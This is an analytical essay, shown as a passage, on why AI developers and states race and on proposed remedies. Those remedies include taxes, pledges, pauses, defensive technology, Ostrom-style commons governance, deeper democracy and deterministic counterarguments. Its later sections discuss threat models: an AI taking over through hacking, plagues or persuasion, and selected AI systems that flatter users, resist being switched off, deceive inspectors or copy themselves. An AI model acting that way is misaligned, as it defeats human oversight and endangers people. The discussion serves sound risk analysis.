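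A tax on training runs would need a very high rate to deter racing. Suppose a run costs $5 billion and finishing first is worth an extra $50 billion. A 100 per cent tax adds only $5 billion to the cost of racing. Even if a careful developer paid no tax, the rate would have to exceed 1,000 per cent to remove the gain. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit on quantity can work better than a price when regulators cannot predict how companies will respond and a small excess does great harm. Both conditions apply to dangerous training runs. A tax would also encourage companies to find methods that need less computing, which would make the next dangerous model easier to build and harder to detect.

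### Pledges that wait for the others

A developer can sign a pledge to be careful that binds it only if its rival signs too. If both sign, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one signs, the pledge has no force, so both race and each gets 2. Signing never leaves a developer worse off than refusing, because the pledge cannot make it the only careful one, with a payoff of 1.

But in the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that signs a conditional pledge and then secretly races can still get a payoff of 4, so the pledge needs inspectors and penalties. In the assurance game, racing alone gives only 2.5, so nobody gains by cheating and signing could be enough.

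In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It would want several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others (Quartz, 2026). It warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that quietly continued could take the lead. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that the plan would need both the United States and China to take part. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted that nobody had yet built a way to check compliance, agreed on the thresholds or chosen a body to call the pause.

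Choosing how many rivals must sign is also difficult. If a pledge among ten developers takes effect once eight have signed, the other two can take the lead. If all ten must sign, any one of them can block it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and some of them never have.

A conditional statement of support for a pause could be informative even without a signed commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, but he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. If he said yes, it would mean that Anthropic prefers a mutual halt and fears only that others would continue. If he said no, better verification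 would not persuade Anthropic to accept a full pause.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can reward companies for being careful. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company adopts a responsible practice and attracts staff and customers because of it, which gives rivals a reason to adopt the practice too. An engineer who leaves a careless company for a careful one lowers the first company's payoff and raises the second's. This works like the payment of 1.5 from the lone racer to its rival, except that employees make the transfer and the companies don't need to sign an agreement.

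Amodei's evidence comes from recruitment. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. He sees a similar effect among customers and in the press.

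This is a chief executive's testimony about his own strategy, and he doesn't say how many practices rivals adopted. But one case is public. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and that within days Sam Altman said OpenAI would do so too. Mowshowitz praises both commitments but finds that neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

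Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic tries to lead in capability to draw other companies towards better practices, which also pushes them to build superintelligence faster. Amodei admits that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. He adds that a company in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one. Mowshowitz treats this as a reason not to lead, since he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead other companies to overestimate its appeal.

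Amodei replies that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Whether the overall effect is good depends on how much danger the copied practices remove and how much time the extra competition takes away, and nobody has measured either. Rivals will also copy a practice more readily if it requires little sacrifice. A company that lets in a few evaluators loses some secrecy and puts up with some annoyance, but one that matches a six-month delay could lose its lead.

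### Building the defences first

Other writers would change the order in which technologies arrive. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development. It does not require anyone to give up a technology forever. A country that will eventually face a new weapon is much better off if the defence is ready first.

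In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, as a containment building does for a reactor. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, limit the harm a risky technology can do, and substitutes provide the same benefit more safely. Their model is climate policy, in which governments have helped solar and wind power develop faster so that people burn less coal.

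In the two-developer game, a good safety technology or substitute raises the payoffs for care. If it added 1.5 to them, care would yield 4.5 against a careful rival and 2.5 against a racing one, and would be the better choice in both cases. Defence raises the payoffs whenever somebody races, because the race does less damage. If it added 0.8 to each of these payoffs, mutual racing would yield 2.8, almost as much as mutual care. But a lone racer would get 4.8, making racing even more tempting, so defences can make a race more survivable without making it less likely.

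Buterin's version, which he calls "d/acc", is mainly about defence. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He argues that people keep their freedom more easily where defence is easy. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with a weak central government. Where attack is easy, he says, people live in constant danger or accept a powerful protector who may never leave. He therefore wants more work on resilient infrastructure, protection from disease, computer security and tools that help people judge what is true.

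Buterin's most developed example is engineered pandemics. In *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a new virus in 2042. Within a day of its sequencing, people can update pocket devices to detect it in the air. Filters in buildings already remove much of the virus. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Instructions for making a vaccine would follow within weeks, but the outbreak ends within two months.

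Several partial defences can together be enough to stop an outbreak. As a hypothetical example, suppose each infected person normally infects three others. Filtered air halves this to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people follow the advice and each of them passes on 60 per cent less virus, the number falls by another 36 per cent, to 0.96, and the outbreak shrinks because the number is below 1.

| Defence | People each case infects | New cases after ten rounds, starting from 1,000 |
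|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 59 million |
| Masks and staying at home | 1.92 | 680,000 |
| Filtered air | 1.5 | 58,000 |
| Both | 0.96 | 660 |

The table ignores immunity and assumes that the measures work independently. Early detection matters for the same reason. If a round takes five days, finding an unchecked virus 15 days sooner means facing a twenty-seventh as many new cases.

These defences have a great advantage over restraint because they do not depend on a rival's good behaviour. A city can clean its air without knowing who might release a virus, and its filters work whether or not other cities install them. The filters also work against colds and flu. The obstacle is an externality, since a landlord who pays for filters gets only part of the benefit. Buterin would fund such work as a public good and publish the designs freely. He has proposed ways to divide the money without a central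 planner. In one, jurors compare two projects at a time and AI models extend their judgements to the rest.

### When attack gets ahead

Filters would do much less against a disease that spreads by touch or through food, and an attacker who knew about the filters could choose such a disease. Because the attacker needs only one route that works, the defender has to protect every important one. No country has built a reliable defence against nuclear weapons in eighty years. Buterin answered in an interview that one field where attack is easier need not be fatal, because strong defences in others can compensate. This is plausible for a war, where a country can lose ground in one place and gain it in another, but secure computers would not protect people from a plague.

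Planners must also know which technologies are defensive. Sandbrink and colleagues say their approach depends on this knowledge and on the ability to change when inventions arrive, and they conclude that each is sometimes possible. Even experts can be unsure whether a technology is defensive. Researchers worked on training language models from human feedback partly to make AI safer, but the method later helped turn those models into popular products, which intensified the race.

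Buterin suggests that a hostile AI might take over by hacking computers, creating a plague or persuading people to trust it, so he recommends better computer security, protection from disease and tools for checking information. These defences are sensible against an AI somewhat stronger than its opponents. They are less convincing against one much more intelligent than the people who designed them, because it may find another way to take over.

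The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that good defences might take decades to spread, while many AI safety researchers expected superintelligence within several years. Those researchers therefore wanted to slow dangerous work as well. In 2025 he accepted that extra measures might be necessary if they were right. He would begin with liability, and if that proved too weak, he would have industrial AI chips stop working unless three major international bodies all signed an approval every week. The signatures would cover all such chips or none, so a government could not easily exempt its own army. He wants the world to be able to cut its computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

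This is a large concession, because the chips would impose a common rule on every developer that used them. Any of the three bodies could switch off most of the world's AI, which is an unusual power for an advocate of decentralisation to accept. Buterin argues that the switch would not affect consumer devices and would do developers little harm until somebody used it. He regards it as a stopgap, because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. The pause would give people time to build the defences, and he thinks a year of emergency work could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

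### Military motives and the need for law

Sharing profits does little to weaken a government's incentive to race if it wants AI for its armed forces. Suppose a state gains 1 by racing alone, of which 0.2 is money and 0.8 is military advantage. If a windfall clause took all the money, the state would still gain 0.8 by racing. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

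O'Keefe and colleagues reply that payments to other countries could make competition between states less hostile. That might help countries that fear poverty more than defeat. Buterin would reduce AI's military value by improving defences, since an AI that is good at breaking into computers is less useful if the enemy's computers are secure. But a state with good defences may feel safer attacking. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences partly because each feared that a protected rival might strike first. Sharing the defensive technology with everyone, as Buterin proposes, reduces this danger, though generals may refuse to share their best defences.

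Many of the new rewards would also need a law. Only a legislature can impose a compute tax, and a country that imposed one alone would handicap its own developers, as the fine on A did. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that their clause needs the consent of individual companies rather than a political majority, and they hope it will lead to wider discussion of taxes. Sandbrink and colleagues list research funding and regulation among the ways to carry out their approach, and they did not mean it to replace other forms of governance.

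Legislators can fund defences such as air filtration more easily than they can pass most laws in this field. They do not have to stop a powerful company, persuade China or prove that superintelligence is near, and they can justify cleaner air by the ordinary illnesses it prevents. But even filtering the air in every public building would leave a country's AI companies with the same reasons to race.

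## The view that the competitive order itself must change

Some writers think these reasons to race are the main danger, whatever the technology. Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American who lectures on the future of civilisation, argues that AI, engineered diseases, nuclear war and ecological collapse all have the same few causes. If governments dealt with one danger but left the causes alone, another would soon take its place. On this view, a law on AI gains a little time, and only a change in how people compete can make civilisation safe.

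### The generator functions

Schmachtenberger calls these causes "generator functions" and describes two in *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, on Civilization Emerging. The first is that "rivalrous (win-lose) games multiplied by exponential technology self terminate." A game is rivalrous if a person, company or country can get ahead at the expense of others, or of something they all share.

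He explains the danger with lions and gazelles in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*. If lions evolve to run slightly faster, they catch the slowest gazelles and the faster ones survive to breed, so neither species gets far ahead. People gain power by inventing things, which is much quicker than evolving, so a fishing fleet can empty a sea before the fish adapt. Rivals also copy and improve each new weapon or machine. All the competitors therefore keep growing more powerful, while the planet they could ruin stays the same size.

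The second generator function is that complicated systems erode the complex systems they depend on. A forest is complex in his sense because it organises itself and grows back after a fire, whereas a house is complicated and cannot rebuild itself. As people turn forests into houses, they depend more on things that cannot repair themselves and have less of the living world that supplies them.

Schmachtenberger says one could prove that a short list of such causes covers every catastrophic risk, but he doesn't give the proof. His case against dealing with one technology at a time also assumes that the danger is spread fairly evenly across technologies. If ten technologies each had a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction this century, the total risk would be about 18 per cent, and making one perfectly safe would reduce it only to about 17. But if AI had a 10 per cent chance and the other nine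 had 1 per cent each, the total would again be about 18 per cent, and making AI safe would roughly halve it. The philosopher Toby Ord's guesses in *The Precipice* (2020) are closer to the uneven case, with a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI and one in six overall.

In the interview, Rutt asks why a democracy couldn't solve the problem with a few strong measures, such as a steep carbon tax. Schmachtenberger replies that the companies it hurt would pay to have it repealed or move abroad, and that countries without the tax would grow faster. When Rutt suggests taxing imports from those countries, Schmachtenberger answers that they could sell to each other instead. This shows that some emissions would move to countries without the tax, but he makes the much stronger claim that the whole approach is formally impossible. In 2023, the European Union adopted a carbon charge on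 imports of steel, cement and a few other goods.

Schmachtenberger also rejects total surveillance, which he considers China's strategy. He expects a surveillance state to collapse because it would stifle the innovation it needs to adapt, whereas Bostrom and Caplan worried that a global tyranny might last forever. He is looking for a "third attractor", his term for an outcome that avoids both catastrophe and authoritarian control.

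To reach it, people would have to build "anti-rivalrous" systems, in which one person's gain is also a gain for others. A supermarket owns enough trolleys for its busiest hour, so no customer minds another using one. Schmachtenberger thinks a city could share cars in the same way and need only about a twentieth as many. People who could use whatever they needed would seek recognition for what they created, and their neighbours would enjoy the results. He knows of no way to build such systems while keeping private property. In an anti-rivalrous version of the two-developer game, A's payoff would rise and fall with B's, so neither could get 4 by leaving the other with 1.

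Sharing cars is much easier than sharing a military lead, because a lead is only worth having if others lack it. Schmachtenberger accepts that nobody has yet adequately specified the new system.

### Kemp on concentrated power

Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies at Cambridge, blames a smaller group of people. *Goliath's Curse* (2025) defines a "Goliath" as a society in which a few people rule the rest by force or the threat of it. According to a summary on Europe.pub, Goliaths grew where people had resources worth looting, a few could monopolise weapons, and the land was hard to leave. As The Irish Times (2025) describes the argument, their elites then competed for status and took over the state, until citizens no longer cooperated when a drought, disease or invasion came.

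In an interview reposted as *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, Kemp says most people don't fall into races for resources, arms and status, only the few who score high on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. His counter-example is the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa, who shared and preserved common land for thousands of years. If he is right, the rivalrous games Schmachtenberger describes largely result from who holds power.

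Kemp's historical evidence is that inequality rose before the Classic Maya, Han China and the western Roman Empire collapsed. But most large states have been very unequal for most of their history, so inequality also preceded their successes. A better test would be whether more equal states survived similar shocks more often. Kemp believes they did, according to Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* (2026). Even so, the fall of an empire is a poor guide to extinction, since people ate better and grew taller after Rome fell, as Kemp observes in The Tyee (2025).

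Kemp's remedy is much deeper democracy. In extracts from the book that appear in the blog post *A History of Societal Collapse* (2025), he proposes that randomly chosen citizens should make national policy and oversee companies, because elections and promotions favour people who want power. Large companies would become workers' cooperatives. Governments would tax wealth heavily and perhaps cap it at $10 million per person, so that the rich could not buy back control. Speaking at Stanford in April 2026, he suggested that citizen juries briefed by experts should have a say in decisions about AI that companies now make alone.

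A jury would help with the externality, since its members share the public's risk and get little of a developer's profit or fame. Racing alone might be worth 2.5 to them instead of 4, so a jury in charge of A would choose care if it expected B to be careful. But if B's owners still valued racing alone at 4, B would race, and the jury would do better to race too (2 against 1). Democracy in one country can change that country's preferences without making restraint safe. If both countries adopted it, they would be in an assurance game, where each would choose care if it expected the other to.

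Kemp also asks people to pledge not to work for "Agents of Doom", which he says include AI labs, fossil-fuel companies and arms manufacturers. Amodei hopes careful engineers will reward careful companies by joining them, whereas Kemp wants those engineers to leave the field. If only the most cautious engineers took the pledge, the labs would be left with the less cautious ones.

### Reputation along the supply chain

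Kristian Rönn, founder of the carbon-accounting company Normative, also blames competition but offers a more definite mechanism. In *The Darwinian Trap* (2024), he points out that no developer can build advanced AI alone. A developer needs chips, the chip-maker needs special machines, and the maker of those machines needs investors. Any of these suppliers or investors could refuse to deal with a reckless company.

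They would use a "reputational market" to decide whom to refuse. Participants would first say what they value, such as health or freedom, and how to measure it. Forecasters would then bet on how each company will affect those measures, and the market would combine their forecasts into a score. In Rönn's example, forecasters expect an oil company to emit 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and cause the loss of 1,053 years of healthy life. If participants give a weight of 0.05 to each million tonnes and 0.1 to each thousand years, the harm comes to about 0.12 (0.3 × 0.05 + 1.053 × 0.1).

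Companies would care about their scores because a low score would damage the scores of the companies they did business with. If forecasters thought a developer was likely to enable a terrorist attack, selling it chips would lower TSMC's score, and selling machines to TSMC would lower ASML's. ASML would want to keep the support of pension funds, which manage $51 trillion in OECD countries. The funds would therefore press ASML, which would press TSMC, which would press the developer until it changed its ways or ran out of chips. This could work like a fine on both A and B, without requiring a treaty.

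Companies already press their suppliers to cut carbon emissions. Normative's clients each invited an average of 19 suppliers to a network for managing emissions. But measuring emissions is a much smaller sacrifice than turning away a rich customer. Existing ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct are also discouraging, because agencies often disagree. Rönn reports an average correlation of only 54 per cent between different agencies' ratings of the same companies, compared with 94 to 96 per cent for credit ratings. He expects a market to do better because it rewards accurate forecasts.

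Forecasters would have no financial reason to predict an extinction, since nobody could collect the winnings afterward. The market would have to reward predictions of warning signs instead, such as models escaping their developers' control. A joint refusal to supply a developer could also lead to an antitrust suit, and a government that made its own chips could ignore the pension funds. Rönn says his markets are "not a silver bullet", and he has supported the EU's AI Act.

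### How farmers share a river

Schmachtenberger's and Rönn's proposals both need rivals to restrain themselves without a single ruler above them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009 for studying when people manage this. The biologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people caught in the tragedy of the commons cannot escape it themselves, so someone outside must impose a solution. Ostrom compared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted with others that had failed. She found that the successes shared eight general principles but no particular rule. She published the principles in *Governing the Commons* (1990) and later reviewed the evidence for them in a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009).

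One of her successful cases is the farmland around Valencia in Spain, where farmers share the water of the river Turia. Eighty-four farmers from two of the canals met in 1435 to agree on written rules. Farmers on a canal take water in a fixed order. Each takes what he needs, and one who misses his turn waits for the next round. The farmer next in line has good reason to watch the one before him.

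Frontier AI developers share one resource, the amount of danger the world can survive, and each developer that trains a riskier model uses up some of it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources to data, computing power and models, rather than to that danger. Communities could pool these and share the benefits, but frontier developers could still race each other.

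| Ostrom's principle | Valencia | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The limits of the resource, and who may use it, are clear | Water goes with particular plots of land | Partly met: the leading developers are few, but nobody knows how much risk is too much |
| 2. Users' benefits match their contributions, and the rules suit local conditions | Farmers with more land get more water and pay more | Not met: developers take most of the profit, and everyone bears the risk |
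| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Farmers elect their canal's officers | Mostly not met: citizens of a few countries can vote for legislators, and most of the world has no say |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | Guards and waiting neighbours keep watch | Partly met: two developers have promised to admit evaluators, but no country inspects another |
| 5. Penalties start small and rise | Fines depend on the offence | Partly met: New York will charge more for repeat violations, but nothing similar exists between countries |
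| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | The canals' officers hold a court every Thursday, without lawyers | Hardly met: lawsuits are slow, and the US-China incident channel is only a start |
| 7. Governments let users organise | Spanish rulers have long accepted the court | In doubt: subscribers are suing developers over an alleged agreement to slow down |
| 8. In large systems, small groups work within larger ones | Each canal runs itself, and the officers jointly manage droughts | Hardly met: company policies, state laws and international talks are barely connected |

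Frontier AI does not fully meet any of Ostrom's eight design principles. That is a bad sign, because Ostrom thought a system with none of these features would probably fail quickly. Of the 33 studies in a review her chapter cites, 24 supported the principles moderately or strongly and only one strongly contradicted them. However, she warned against treating the list as a blueprint, and nearly all the evidence comes from studies of local resources.

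AI is harder to manage than an irrigation canal for two reasons. First, mild penalties work for irrigation because one farmer's first offence does little damage, whereas an AI developer's first serious mistake could be an existential catastrophe. In the hills of Nepal, for example, Ostrom saw a cow that villagers had penned after its owner broke the irrigation rules and ignored a warning. They kept the cow and its milk until he paid a small fee. Second, Valencia's farmers lived under a state that could stop a neighbouring town from seizing the river by force, but no higher authority can protect the United States and China from each other in this way.

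Ostrom's experiments are more encouraging. *Beyond Markets and States* reports that anonymous volunteers who could not communicate took too much from a shared resource. When the experimenters let them talk, they took less and earned more, although nothing enforced their promises. People can therefore do better than the prisoner's dilemma predicts. The heads of frontier developers could talk too, but they have far more at stake than the volunteers, and antitrust lawyers may advise against it.

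Her work also counts against Schmachtenberger's most radical claim. Valencia's farmers owned their land and competed to sell their crops. They protected the river by changing the rules for water, without first abolishing private property.

### Whether reformers would lose

A common objection is that such large changes would come too late. An article on the New Zealand site Scoop argues that the crisis is global while democracies are local, and calls it a fantasy that citizens' assemblies will suddenly appear in every country. Kemp replies that people wrongly find machine intelligence easier to imagine than large-scale democracy. He may be right, but his reply does not address how long the change would take.

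Some changes to the competitive order can be quick. Ireland's assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens first met in October 2016, and by May 2018 voters had approved the change to abortion law that it recommended. But Ireland had no rival to fear in that case. In notes on Civilization Emerging, Schmachtenberger accepts that heavy investment might slow individual risks for a while. Ordinary laws and treaties could therefore provide time for slower reforms.

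Schmachtenberger himself raises the harder objection, that reformers would lose to rivals who did not reform. Warlike cultures wiped out gentler ones, and he expects a country that limited inequality to lose a war against one where three men own almost everything, because a few people coordinate more easily than a million. He answers that a small society in which nobody gained by lying would solve problems faster than others. It would export its solutions, and outsiders would want to join or copy it. They could not turn its way of cooperating into a weapon, because adopting it would change how they behaved.

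But a rival could take this society's inventions without adopting its way of life, much as Chinese developers already learn from American models. Schmachtenberger expects other countries to leave the society in peace because it would be useful to them and would not threaten them, but this expectation is hard to reconcile with the history he describes.

A stronger reply is that cooperation can be an advantage. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) interprets Ostrom's principles as ways to make selection pressures favour cooperation. With good monitoring and penalties, a farmer who steals water ends up worse off than his honest neighbours, and a village that maintains its canals grows more food than one that doesn't. Greater equality need not weaken a country either. Kemp notes that the top rate of American income tax was above 90 per cent from 1944 to 1963, when the economy was booming. These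 were also years of intense rivalry with the Soviet Union. However, few Americans paid the top rate on much of their income.

These examples show that reform does not always weaken a country, but in neither case did a country give up a decisive weapon while a rival kept developing it.

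## The view that the incentives cannot be escaped

Some writers think that no country will ever give up a decisive weapon while a rival keeps developing it, and that no law, treaty or reform can change this. Their view is a form of technological determinism, which holds that human choices can barely alter the course of technology. Some determinists welcome that course, while others despair of it.

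Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate every job in the economy, think automation is inevitable and welcome it. In *The future of AI is already written*, they compare humanity to a stream flowing down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. They conclude that a company that refuses to build AI that replaces workers changes only who builds it. They expect automation to bring great wealth and new medical cures, and they end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who shares much of their determinism, points out that they argue at length that automation is inevitable but spend only about a paragraph and a half, without evidence, on why it will turn out well.

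The best-known despairing version of this view is the blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He names multipolar traps after Moloch, a god to whom people supposedly sacrificed their children in return for victory in war. One of his examples is an island where rats have plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food runs short. Rats that give up art to look for food then leave more offspring, until no rat makes art any more. In such a trap, competitors who refuse to sacrifice something they value disappear, and the rest gain no advantage over one another.

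Alexander thinks four things have protected people from this fate: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the fact that companies and politicians often succeed by giving people what they want. He expects technology to weaken all of them. For instance, a coffee grower has to treat workers tolerably only until a robot can pick the beans, and programs that copy themselves could use up any surplus. A country that banned dangerous research would lose to countries that didn't. The only way out he sees is to build a superintelligence that shares human values and let it suppress all competition. But somebody would have to build it before anyone built a worse one, so every developer that trusts itself has another reason to hurry.

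Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander assumes completely selfish competitors, and that making them even 95 per cent selfish would give kindness a chance. That may be enough where the temptation is small, but not in the two-developer game. Suppose each developer adds 5 per cent of its rival's payoff to its own. Against a careful rival, racing is worth 4.05 and being careful is worth 3.15. Being careful becomes the better choice only if each developer gives its rival's payoff more than half the weight it gives its own.

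Quillette's *The Innovation Trap*, from March 2026, is more cautious. It describes four tendencies that reinforce one another: people keep inventing, inventions spread, powerful inventions can do both good and harm, and nobody can take them back. The essay presents these as historical patterns rather than fixed laws. It calls regulation essential if AI is as risky as many experts think, but doubts that regulators can restrain the incentives.

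Four separate arguments support these views.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous invention | An invention becomes possible once certain earlier ones exist. Several people then reach it independently. | Stopping one inventor changes who makes it, but hardly when. |
| Selection among states and companies | Some technologies make their users more powerful. Rivals without them lose, or copy those who have them. | These technologies spread, whatever most people want. |
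| Selection among AI systems | AI systems vary, new ones resemble old ones, and some kinds spread faster. Ruthless systems spread faster than scrupulous ones. | Ruthless systems become the most common. |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent. Competition pushes them to replace people with AI. | Institutions, including the law, stop responding to people. |

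### Inventions that several people make

In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day. Barnett and colleagues add that societies with no contact also develop in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europeans for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, money, tax officials and cities with rectangular street grids.

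These cases show that ideas recur, but they are weaker evidence about timing. Europeans had smelted iron for more than two thousand years by 1519, and nobody in Mexico had discovered how. Some inventions also appear long after they become possible. A hot-air balloon needs little more than cloth, paper and fire, but as far as anyone knows, nobody flew in one until 1783. Lists of simultaneous inventions leave out inventions that people could have made but never did.

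Countries that share a discovery can also use it differently. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Italy closed its last reactor in 1990.

The argument is strongest against restraint by one person or company. If Hall had given up, Héroult would have carried on, but a rule that covered both could have delayed the discovery. Such a rule would have been hard to enforce because Hall worked in a shed at his family's home, but a frontier developer needs an enormous data centre. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 did not exist until about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They take this as evidence that inventions follow quickly once the conditions are right. But if new models can't be trained until there are enough chips, governments that control the supply of chips can influence when the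 models arrive.

### Competition between states

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe, who helped develop the idea of structural risk, offered a reason why people usually use powerful inventions even though they don't have to. In his theory, which he called military-economic adaptationism, countries that adopt powerful technologies can conquer or outgrow those that don't, so in the long run the countries with influence are the ones that adopted or copied them in time. Japan fits this pattern. It had kept most foreigners out for two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades it had built a modern army and modern industries.

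Dafoe also used this theory to reconcile determinists with scholars who emphasise human choice. Someone who studies one company over a few years sees people making real choices, but over centuries of rivalry between many states, competition eliminates most choices that reduce a country's power.

Danger alone may not stop a government under this pressure. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they use them, but who are certain to lose a war if only the enemy does. They may reasonably accept the risk. If the enemy does the same and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²), and neither has gained an advantage.

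The pressure depends on how large the advantage is and how quickly it comes. If two countries start with equal economies, and the careful one grows by 3 per cent a year while its rival grows by 5, the rival's economy will be only about 21 per cent larger after ten years. If AI lets the rival grow by 30 per cent a year, its economy will be about ten times as large as the careful country's after the same period. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to have this kind of effect, and they use the same reasoning to explain two apparent counterexamples. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do nearly the same job. Human cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation.

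But selection works only if some rivals can survive and act outside the rule. Alexander's example involves thousands of rats that cannot negotiate, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers, mostly in two countries whose governments can bargain, inspect and threaten. Conquest has rarely eliminated a country since 1945, so powerful technologies now spread mainly because governments decide to copy them. If a common rule covered every country able to build a technology, no outsider could win by building it.

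Quillette replies that a global ban on AI would probably be unenforceable, because chips circulate much more freely than the materials for nuclear weapons. This objection is serious for a permanent ban but weaker for a limit of several years on the largest projects, because those are hard to hide.

The argument also assumes that the technology gives power to whoever builds it. A superintelligence that nobody could control would give its builder no power, and a country that it destroyed could not spread that country's methods. Leaders who were sure of this would have no reason to race. The pressure to race therefore depends partly on what leaders believe about the danger, and evidence can change their beliefs.

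### Whether a delay is worth anything

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. This matters because a delay gives people time to make the technology safer. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects total determinism and thinks people can still develop some technologies before others. *Human Agency at Stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

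Suppose a powerful AI is certain to arrive and has a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction if it arrives now. If each year of preparation removes a tenth of the remaining risk, a five-year delay lowers the chance to about 12 per cent (20 × 0.9⁵). With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save about 650 million lives on average.

Barnett and colleagues want to hurry because they think the benefits of automation will far exceed the costs, and a delay would postpone its medical cures. About 60 million people die each year. If the new AI could have saved half of them, 150 million more people would die during a five-year delay. The delay is still worthwhile with these invented figures, but if each year of preparation removed only a fiftieth of the risk, the delay would save about as many lives as it lost. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. Either way, even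 if the AI is certain to arrive, whether to delay it depends on how much safer the delay would make it.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks argues that competition also shapes AI systems themselves, through natural selection. Natural selection can occur without genes, wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies adapt them for different jobs, build new models from old ones, and copy the successful ones.

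Hendrycks fears that the AI systems that spread fastest will be "selfish", meaning only that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. An AI agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. A model that tells its users what they want to hear may keep more of them, and one that runs much of a company's daily work is hard to switch off. Companies that still check every decision will fall behind those that don't. He thinks competition has been eroding safety for years. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, but developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform better and are much harder to understand.

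Even a small advantage can be decisive. Suppose half of all AI agents are strict about the law and half are lax, and businesses copy the lax ones 10 per cent faster in each round. The lax agents will make up 72 per cent of the total after ten rounds and over 99 per cent after fifty. But if inspectors also remove a fifth of the lax agents in each round, the lax agents multiply 0.88 times as fast as the strict ones (1.1 × 0.8). Their share then falls to 22 per cent after ten rounds and about 0.2 per cent after fifty.

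So people can direct selection, much as breeders did when they turned wolves into dogs. Web browsers, another of Hendrycks's examples, also vary, copy one another and compete, and nobody has lost control of them. The danger is greater if AI systems can deceive inspectors, or can copy themselves and design their successors without human help, because people would then no longer be selecting them. Inspectors would have to act before AI systems reached that stage.

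Hendrycks thinks the incentives could be escaped if unprecedented cooperation between companies and countries removed the competition that drives selection. He also wants AI to have rules like those for aviation, but written before accidents happen rather than in response to them.

### When institutions no longer need people

Inspectors can keep removing dangerous systems only as long as their government wants them to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments could stop serving people without a coup or a machine rebellion. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need them. A government needs workers to tax, and soldiers and officials to carry out its orders. Companies need employees and customers, and most customers have money only because somebody pays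 them to work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century.

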